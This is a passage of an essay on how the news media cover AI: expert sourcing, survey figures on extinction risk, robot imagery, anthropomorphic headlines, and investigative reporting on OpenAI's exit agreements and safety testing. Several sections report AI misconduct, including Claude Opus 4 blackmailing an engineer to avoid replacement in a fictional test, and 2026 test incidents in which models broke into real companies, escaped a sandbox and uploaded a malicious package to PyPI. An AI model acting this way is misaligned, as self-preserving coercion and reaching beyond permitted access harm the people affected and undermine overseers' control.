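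The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned. The most mentioned scholars were mostly not the most cited ones, although Ryazanov and colleagues describe them that way. The ten with the most citations received only 7.5% of British mentions and 3.6% of American ones, and the team found no statistical link between citations and mentions.

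Ties to industry mattered much more. The 49 scholars who had them received 64.8% of all mentions but only 18.3% of citations. Journalists may prefer company researchers, but companies also hire academics who are already famous, so the data cannot show whether the ties or the fame came first.

Only 18 of the 300 scholars were women. The eight in the United States received 11.4% of American mentions, about twice their share of the list, while the ten in Britain received 1.4% of British mentions, about a fifth of their share of the list. With so few women, one or two well-known people could account for the difference.

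In a more recent Spanish study, *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) identified 529 sources in 311 articles that El País and El Mundo published in the first half of 2025. Business and other professional sources made up 49%, academics 31% and government 13%. The first category includes consultants, so the 49% does not show that industry's share has grown since the British study.

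Women made up 27% of the Spanish sources, close to their share of about 29% of people in Spanish news generally. They were 19% of sources in articles about the technology itself and 40% in articles about education. By comparison, ANU Fenner School's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) puts women's share at 45% in Australian science news from 2018 to 2022.

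These counts all cover AI news in general, and there is much less evidence about extinction stories. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, found 196 relevant British newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release and read five of them closely. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton recurred as sources, and only one article seriously questioned the motives of the people giving warnings. The articles typically quoted an influential person on extinction and then changed the subject, with little about how extinction might happen. Five articles are too few to show how common these patterns are, and Horváthová acknowledges starting the project as a critic of the media's focus on distant apocalypse.

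A few reporters also write a large share of the stories. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Nguyen and Hekman found a small group of "AI alpha journalists" in their sample of 3,098 articles. One of these journalists, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, or about one in 15. One such reporter's contacts and judgement can therefore affect a noticeable part of the coverage.

### When only the vendor speaks

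Vicsek and colleagues' study of three elite American newspapers gives the clearest evidence that an article's tone is related to whom it quotes. They recorded whether each article quoted people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers describing their own systems.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
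| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This does not prove that vendors' quotes made the articles favourable. A short item about a new product is likely to be positive and to quote only its maker, whereas a reporter investigating a failure will look for critics. Journalists can also challenge a vendor without quoting anyone else. In The New York Times, 38% of the vendor-only articles emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. The Times articles often did so because the reporters criticised the product themselves.

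Of the articles that quoted former employees of AI companies, 56% emphasised costs, as did 63% of those that quoted politicians. Activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those emphasised costs.

Catastrophic risk complicates this pattern, because some of the people warning about AI also build it. An article that quotes only AI executives could be very alarming and still depend entirely on people with a financial interest in AI.

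### Why the same people keep appearing

Reporters on deadline need sources who answer quickly and speak clearly, which a new contact may not do. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that when broadcasters find a good speaker, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some journalists also said they took quotes from other outlets or press releases. A researcher who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in several more, even without giving another interview.

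Companies make themselves easy to quote. One journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI, and many universities cannot match the companies' press operations. Some of the journalists interviewed denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly.

Limited access further narrows reporters' choice of sources. The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it, and they may not be free to discuss it. Hall (2026) covered Jacob Coxon's resignation in the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Coxon, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Hall used the two researchers' public statements and interviewed security specialists at other companies. One of these specialists, Artem Dinaburg,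 declined to predict the future and said that recent incidents with AI models had generally been security incidents.

Prizes give a few scientists lasting authority. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated, so a reporter can quote a prize-winner for either position. The award is good evidence that all three understand neural networks, but not that they can predict how societies will use or control AI.

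### What would balanced coverage be?

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favors one of them. Climate change is the standard example. Researchers have repeatedly found that well over 90% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. A broadcast debate between one scientist who accepts this and one who denies it misrepresents the field, and critics can use that percentage to measure by how much.

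AI catastrophe has no comparable benchmark. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

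*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 1,321 people answered one version of the question. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A journalist could accurately call either figure the average, and readers would get quite different impressions.

Many of these researchers are on neither side of the usual debate. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. If a programme pairs a guest who is sure of doom with one who dismisses the risk, it leaves out this group.

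The survey's numbers are also uncertain. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and their results varied greatly with the wording of the question. They asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. The survey also predates three years of rapid progress. Its organisers repeated it in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon".

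In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of question altogether. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides the diversity of their views. In their own survey, which had 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3% with the prominence of existential risk in the media.

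However, a person's greatest worry may not be the outcome they consider most severe. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may worry more about disinformation, which is already widespread, so the two surveys do not contradict each other. The figures for existential risk and malicious use are also low partly because the answers varied so widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar spread in their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

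Whether coverage is balanced therefore depends on the standard. If coverage should match researchers' main worries, extinction deserves a small share of it, but if it should reflect both the probability and the scale of a harm, even a 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal. Surveys can inform the choice of standard, but that choice is a judgement about the purpose of news.

Whichever standard journalists use, they can mislead readers by selecting experts for their conclusions. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone very soon. The list shows that some experts hold this view but not how many disagree, and a list of nine sceptics would have the same fault.

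### Reporting one insider's estimate

Hubinger's statement that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade makes a good test case. A story could report it like this:

> AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, an Anthropic insider has warned.

This leaves out the time period and turns "greater than 10%" into a precise figure. Readers also can't tell whether 10% is a measurement, a calculation or an opinion.

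Chen's (2026) article for Auton AI News, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, reports Hubinger's estimate correctly in the text, but its headline attributes the number to Coxon and changes the date. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, without giving a probability. The change of date matters because, if the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* keeps the "more than", the ten-year period and the attribution to a safety researcher at Anthropic, so a headline can be short without making these errors.

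A fuller version might read:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. Anthropic is developing AI far more capable than people and preparing to sell shares to the public, but Hubinger says the company does not yet have a plan for keeping such AI under control. Other estimates of the risk vary widely, and many are lower. In a survey in May and June, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if the technology advances rapidly, and 1% if it advances slowly.

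The fuller version separates whether Anthropic has a plan, which Hubinger is well placed to know, from the probability, which is a forecast about the whole world. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that the media rarely distinguish what an insider like Coxon can know from what lies outside his expertise.

The sentence about Anthropic's shares lets a reporter disclose a possible interest without claiming that it explains the warning. The reporter should also ask whether Hubinger owns any of them, since the warning could raise or lower their value.

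The choice of comparison needs as much care as the estimate itself. The expert figures in the fuller version come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Each of the following comparisons is accurate, but they would make Hubinger look very different:

| Comparison | Result | Impression of Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, on extinction or a similar outcome | 38–51% gave at least 10% | Fairly common |
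| Expert panel in 2026, on an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2050 | Median of 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress | High |
| AI researchers in 2024, on their greatest worry | 3% named existential risk | Eccentric |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Median of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment | Low |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event on the subject, so it is a poor guide to expert opinion. The 2024 survey contains no probability estimates. The 2023 survey does, but the version of the question with the 5% median had no deadline, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. The 2026 panel is the best match because it is recent and its forecasts have dates, although they concern a catastrophe less severe than extinction. Even assuming rapid progress and a 2050 deadline, the panel's median is half of Hubinger's minimum. A reporter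 can therefore fairly call his estimate high, while noting that many AI researchers have given similar figures with no deadline.

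## Robot pictures and language that makes AI seem human

Anthropomorphism means describing a machine in terms normally used for people, such as wanting, lying or escaping. In AI news it appears in pictures as well as words, and much of it comes from headline writers and picture editors rather than reporters.

### How common are robot pictures?

The familiar pictures of AI are white humanoid robots, glowing blue brains and stills from the Terminator films. Critics object that these pictures give software a body and an apparent mind, and leave out the people who build and run it. A picture can be alarming without a robot, though, as with Time's 2023 cover "The End of Humanity", which used lettering instead.

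Scholars often assume that frightening robots dominate the news. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics, who thought that stories about AI were split between threats and miracle solutions. The interviewers did not examine the stories themselves.

Studies that count the pictures have reached different results. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group AI news pictures by visual similarity and found three visual frames: how close AI seems to daily life, AI as a friend or rival of people, and sensationalism, with strong reds and blues or famous faces. Robots were the most common type of image, and their share grew between 2015 and 2019.

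A study of 818 hand-coded pictures from six German national newspapers and magazines found a different result. The coders listed every object in each picture, so a person beside a robot counted as two objects. People made up about 45% of the objects both in 2019 and in the year from November 2022, usually because the picture showed someone the article was about. Robots fell from 16% of objects to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. Only 8% of the later articles about generative AI had a robot picture.

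The number of robots still rose, from about 35 to 67, because the papers printed far more pictures of AI. Nearly all the later robots were humanoid. The coders judged that robots generally suited the articles they illustrated. Many of those articles were about reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error. That judgement is generous, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots and game-playing programs that have no body.

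The German count covers AI news in general, not just news about catastrophe, and it includes only serious print titles, leaving out tabloids and websites. *Robots and Code* examines selected German articles about AI's risks and dangers from January to September 2024, and describes a tendency to illustrate them with robots, androids and computer code. Both accounts could be right if robot pictures are uncommon in AI news overall but common in frightening stories. To find out, researchers would have to record the subject of each article along with its picture.

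### Why picture desks choose them

A language model has no appearance, so a picture editor has little to show apart from a screen, a logo or an executive. Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, explains in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that most newsrooms rely on stock libraries, which have few images of AI other than blue brains and cyborgs. A separate department usually chooses the pictures, and the writer, who knows whether the story concerns a chatbot or a medical scanner, seldom has a say.

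Mustaklem traces the style of robot pictures to computer graphics of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Later artists made the style more lifelike but didn't rethink it. Image generators are unlikely to solve the problem, because they were trained on the same pictures. When the interviewer asked ChatGPT to illustrate recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

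News organisations also reuse old illustrations. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reported for Axios that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test. The illustration shows robot fingers gripping Google's search bar. The image's web address contains a date in July 2025, so Axios had probably made it for an earlier story. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), an Android Authority article about the same news, has a picture of a phone. The phone is also unrelated to the break-ins, but it doesn't portray the software as a robot.

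Better Images of AI is the best-known attempt to give picture editors an alternative to robot pictures. Academics, artists, diversity advocates and non-profit organisations set up the project, which opened a free image library in December 2021. *Better Images of AI Launches a Free Stock Image Library* (Price, 2021) repeats the project's claim to offer the first commissioned and curated stock images of AI. The pictures have Creative Commons licences, so others can reuse them. Many show the human side of the technology. One collage uses mirrors and human figures to suggest that AI's data comes from people.

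Evidence that newsrooms use the library is anecdotal. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that the project had been in touch with The Guardian, which "sometimes seems to be using their images". She also said that none of the pictures had suited a healthcare client of hers. Robots became less common in the German press, but by then editors could show ChatGPT instead, so the decline does not measure the project's success. ChatGPT's interface and computer chips tied as the most common computer images in the later German sample.

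*Generative AI models generate AI hype* argues that robot pictures hide the fact that AI is a tool, and cites a British survey in which 25% of people defined AI as robots. The paper attributes this partly to the media. The survey alone cannot separate the influence of news pictures from that of films.

### Measuring human language

Ryazanov and colleagues also used their software, which labelled the situations described in AI news, to find sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker. The software labels AI as a "Cognizer" in "AI thinks" and as a "Speaker" in "the AI wrote". Such sentences fell from 3.22% of all sentences about AI before ChatGPT's release to 2.33% after it, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was much more AI news.

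About two-thirds of the fall in the percentage comes from the decline of a single cliché. In 2022, news sites ran many stories in which an image generator aged a celebrity, with lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". The two coders counted 42 and 48 sentences of this kind among the 190 earlier ones, but only 11 and 17 in a sample of 200 later ones. Without these sentences, the share would have fallen from roughly 2.4–2.5% to 2.1–2.2%.

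The coders often disagreed about how human a sentence made AI seem. They chose the same category for 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The coder with a computer science background tended to read terms such as "machine learning" as ordinary technical vocabulary, while the social scientist tended to read them as giving a machine human qualities. Both found that language about tasks grew fastest, especially language about communication, such as "we asked AI". That phrase may just be a convenient way to describe typing a question into a chatbot.

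The measure also excludes pronouns and human names for products. It covers only two of the four kinds of anthropomorphism identified by Nanna Inie and colleagues, which present machines as thinkers, communicators, agents or living things. A headline about an AI model that "escaped" presents it as an agent, which is not one of the two, so the 2.33% does not include the language most relevant to loss of control.

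The anxiety index in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, a study of headlines in ten newspapers, takes account of headlines that make AI the subject of a human action. The researchers connect such wording with "sociotechnical blindness", other scholars' term for forgetting that AI always operates together with people and institutions. For instance, "AI rejects job applicants" doesn't mention the employer that bought the software.

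Headlines are more anthropomorphic than the research behind them. Myra Cheng and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a measure called AnthroScore. Their method hides the AI term in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is:

log (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

A positive score means that "he" or "she" fits better than "it". News headlines scored higher than research papers, so journalists add some of the humanlike language when they report the research. Ryazanov and colleagues say that much of it is arguably already in the papers and in company press releases.

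Critics worry that describing AI in human terms leads people to trust it too much. Inie and colleagues tested this on members of the public and found that such descriptions do not necessarily raise trust. They can still mislead people about what happened in a particular case, even if people's general trust in AI stays the same.

### From LaMDA to the blackmail test

Three stories about chatbots show how the press covered apparently human behaviour before the break-ins of 2026. The evidence got much better from the first story to the last, but the headlines did not always reflect this.

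In June 2022, The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, thought the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had published a transcript in which LaMDA produced sentences about a fear of being switched off. The headline, "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life", attributed the claim to him without endorsing it. The reporter, Nitasha Tiku, also tried the system. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot. The exchange suggests a simpler explanation, that LaMDA's statements about itself depended on how people questioned it.

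In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent two hours chatting with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sometimes used the name Sydney. It generated messages that declared love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript under a headline that quoted the chatbot as saying it wanted to be alive. Roose had asked it to imagine its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, so he had prompted some of the darker output. He also told readers he did not think the system was sentient. The headline omitted both facts. The story still identified a real fault in the product, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

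The blackmail story of May 2025 came from an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had designed the situation to leave the model few options besides blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

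TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". "Blackmail" is a fair name for the messages the model wrote, but the second half of the headline is misleading because it suggests that real engineers tried to switch the model off and received threats. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", at least makes the behaviour conditional, but it too leaves out that the scenario was fictional.

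Lemoine selected his transcript himself from conversations with a chatbot, whereas the blackmail figure came from repeated runs under stated conditions, so other researchers could vary those conditions and see whether the behaviour changed. A reporter can present the figure as a finding about what the model does in that situation without deciding whether the model feels anything. The artificial set-up limits how far the finding applies to ordinary use, so it is the detail readers most need in a headline.

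### "Hacked", "escaped" and "broke out"

In the summer of 2026, four AI labs disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, testers tell a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. Its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

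Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company said a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions stated that it had no access. Claude reached the internet through this open connection without having to break through anything.

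Fortune's headline for Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, described something that had not happened. The article was largely an Associated Press report. PBS ran much the same text under the headline *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so the cage metaphor came from Fortune's headline and not from the reporting. Axios used an even plainer headline, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

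The OpenAI story seems to have influenced coverage of the later incidents. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had hacked three organisations after "exploiting weaknesses in their testing environments", which fits OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's. When Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) opened by adding Meta to the companies with "AI agents going rogue". Further down, it quoted Irregular, the firm that ran the test, saying that the incident "did not involve a sandbox escape". (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software.) AJC's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that the model had accessed the internet "on its own", then gave Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration had allowed it to.

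Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test by Irregular. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google's AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise described an escape in its headline and a misconfiguration in its summary. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Irregular's explanation that a fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain and that some test environments had internet access by mistake.

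Other headlines shifted attention to the people involved. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) made the testing firm the subject, and a subheading in Kerns pointed to human error. Axios gave Sabin's article three titles, using "hacked" on the page, "mishap" for social media and "accessed" for browser tabs. Researchers who code headlines could get three different results from this article, depending on which title their database stored.

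Anthropic's own view changed in September, when it published a longer assessment that also covered a fourth incident. In July it had written that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the simulation, and had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In the assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now judged the behaviour misaligned and identified two problems:

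- **Biased reasoning:** the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing.
- **Recklessness:** they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and fifteen real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also gave the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to identify it as coming from real systems.

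The assessment also doesn't support the more dramatic readings. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight. The company was judging its own product, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for a separate investigation.

The table compares the wording in the news with these findings.

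| Wording | Do the facts support it? | What it adds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Hacked" | Yes: the models entered real systems without permission | Leaves out that testers had told them to hack a fictional target |
| "Escaped", "breakout", "broke out of its cage" | Yes for OpenAI's models at Hugging Face; no for the tests with an open connection | Adds a wish to get free |
| "On its own" | Partly: nobody directed the model to the internet, but people had left the connection open | Leaves out the testers' mistake |
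| "Going rogue" | Partly: the models went beyond what the testers intended | Adds rebellion, or a goal of the model's own |
| "Believed", "mistakenly" | Uncertain: for Mythos 5, the evidence counts against a simple mistake | Adds an innocent state of mind |
| "Mishap", "human error" | Yes, for the open connection | Leaves out what the models did once they had it |

"Believed" is as anthropomorphic as "escaped", although it makes the model look better. Google also used the word in its September statement, saying that Gemini had accessed three websites it "believed" were part of the test and had stopped after determining that they belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua, Google did not consider this a case of misalignment. Gemini may well have behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic had made a similar claim in July and withdrew it after further tests, so reporters had reason to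 ask Google what evidence it had for its claim.

### When mechanical wording misleads

Language that makes AI seem human is hardest to justify when it describes an inner life. "Wants to be free" implies feelings and a lasting purpose, but Anthropic's findings can be explained without either. Such words can also shift responsibility from people to software. Readers who are told that Claude escaped may not ask who failed to contain it, or why neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed for months.

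Purely mechanical wording has the opposite fault. A headline such as "Misconfiguration exposes companies during AI test" is accurate but suggests that the software was passive. Mythos 5 needed a phone number in order to open an email account, which it needed to upload its package. When it couldn't get a free number, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. After these failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. "Tried" and "in order to" are the natural words for this sequence, and a description without them would be longer and harder to follow.

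These words can be justified if they help predict what an AI system will do. For example, people can predict a chess program's next move by treating it as if it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. On the same basis, a reporter can write that a model "pursued" a task if it kept finding new methods when earlier ones stopped working.

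The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation and tested several models. Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the set-up alone had caused the behaviour, the rates should have been similar. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

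The three models in the July report also behaved differently, which a headline about "Claude" cannot convey:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real.
- **An internal research model** concluded that its target was real and stopped, although in most reruns it continued the attack.

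"Recognised" and "concluded" are also words we normally use for people. Here they describe statements in the models' written reasoning, which researchers can check against what the models then did, and a careful reporter would explain that. A headline has less room, but it can still include both the instruction and the action, as in "Told to hack a fictional company, AI models broke into real ones". This wording doesn't suggest that the models escaped or that the break-ins were a technical fault.

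## Reporting from inside the AI companies

Much of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the AI labs whose models carried them out. Reporters can check a lab's account only if they obtain documents or talk to people who work or used to work there. This kind of reporting has grown since 2023, and most of it is about OpenAI.

### From profiles to documents

Coverage of AI labs used to consist largely of product reviews and founder profiles. Reviews are still useful for judging whether AI works today. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the site's editor, Nilay Patel, complains that people forget to ask this when they discuss what AI might do. But a reviewer can't tell how long a company tested a model for dangerous abilities, and a profile depends heavily on its subject. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer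 of Our Age* (2023) opens with OpenAI's chief executive on stage with a Buddhist monk.

Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 for MIT Technology Review and described a secretive company that did not live up to its promise of openness. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) used documents to explain Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. It reported that Altman would effectively hand Microsoft control until OpenAI had earned more than enough to repay it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman ten months later without Microsoft's agreement, so Microsoft had less control than Fortune's account suggested.

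Reporters could find inside sources more easily as people fell out with OpenAI. Goldman (2024) notes that hundreds of staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman returned, but by the following May several prominent people had left and accused the company of abandoning its principles. Lawsuits later produced emails and sworn testimony, which reporters could quote without having to hide a source's identity.

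### How reporters get the story and check it

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, later described her methods to McKenzie in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, so this story shows unusually well how such reporting is done.

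Piper had heard rumours of the agreement for years, but anyone who confirmed them risked breaking it. Reporters can get around this by finding someone who never signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing. People who give up a fortune to speak freely may think worse of the company than colleagues who signed, so the sources available to reporters may be skewed. Other sources share documents in confidence, and the careful ones use a personal email account or the encrypted messaging app Signal.

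Companies can also try to find out who has been talking. Futurism reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, and asked for "every former employee we had spoken to". NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received legal demands. Johnston's group had helped compile the "OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts, which Nolan (2025) covered in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

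Reporters need to confirm that a document is genuine. They can compare copies from several people, check names and dates, and ask someone who took part in the events. Piper reviewed emails between departing employees and OpenAI's human resources staff. The most useful came from employees who had insisted on discussing the agreement by email rather than by phone, which left a written record of the company's answers.

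Readers seldom see these checks, but the wording of an article gives clues. Willison (2023), in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported*, works through a New York Times story about OpenAI's board:

| Wording | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| An email "viewed by The New York Times" | A source showed reporters the email, and they relied on it without further sources |
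| "A person involved in the conversations" | One source, whom the reporters trusted enough to use alone |
| "Two people familiar with the board's deliberations" | Two sources in a position to know, possibly at second hand |
| "Three people who were on the call" | Three witnesses whose accounts matched |

Simon Willison, a software developer who once worked for The Guardian, inferred these meanings without asking the reporters. Two people "familiar" with a decision may have heard about it from the same director, in which case the second provides little extra confirmation.

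Before publication, reporters ask the company to comment. Some tell it only that they have "some reporting" and would like to talk. Piper told OpenAI exactly what she had found and asked to see the agreement, but got no reply. She thinks that five years earlier a press officer would have been more likely to talk off the record, and that OpenAI might have fixed the policy before the story ran. Patrick McKenzie, who once worked in communications at the payments company Stripe, thinks press officers stopped asking to talk off the record because they expected reporters to embarrass them for it.

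Reporters also have to consider why a source is talking. A former employee may be bitter, own shares or work for a competitor. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, told The Verge that he spent months investigating lurid personal allegations that Altman's rivals treated as fact. He found nothing to corroborate them, and he said Elon Musk and Musk's associates seemed to be circulating some of the dossiers on Altman. A hostile source can still hand over an authentic memo, so a bad motive is a reason to look for documents rather than discard the story.

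Newsrooms also have motives. Former New York Times journalists told Piper that the paper wanted its technology reporters to look for things they could hold companies accountable for. Others at the paper told her they had felt no such pressure.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper published her story on 17 May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike's first statement was just "I resigned", and readers wondered why so few former staff would say more.

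The agreement was one explanation. Employees who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Piper had seen the agreement herself, and Kokotajlo's account showed that at least one person had expected to lose their equity.

After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." A day after the story appeared, Altman acknowledged the clause and apologised. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that he "did not know this was happening".

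Piper then published documents that cast doubt on this. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said they suggested that Altman did know. Business Insider reported more cautiously that his signature was on the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. The signature shows that he approved papers giving the company great power over former employees' stakes, but not that he had read the relevant passages or knew how staff were using them.

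Within days, the story led OpenAI to start contacting former employees to release them from the ban on criticism. In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff took their concerns to The New York Times, where he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. Their complaints were mostly about the company's priorities and its treatment of critics. Many readers still wanted details, as the title of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests. The exit agreements showed why the public might not hear about it if OpenAI had built something dangerous, though they were not evidence that it had.

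### How long OpenAI tested its models

Two newspapers reported that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for the model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. Within days, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask about the company's safety practices.

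In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to evaluate its models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week for the model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

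This evidence is harder to judge than a contract. Eight sources are good evidence that testing got shorter, but automated tests could check the same things in less time. The comment about GPT-4 matters more than the number of days, because it describes what a short test could miss. To show that testing had got worse, a reporter would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped, or find a danger that was discovered only after a release.

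### The model OpenAI did not release

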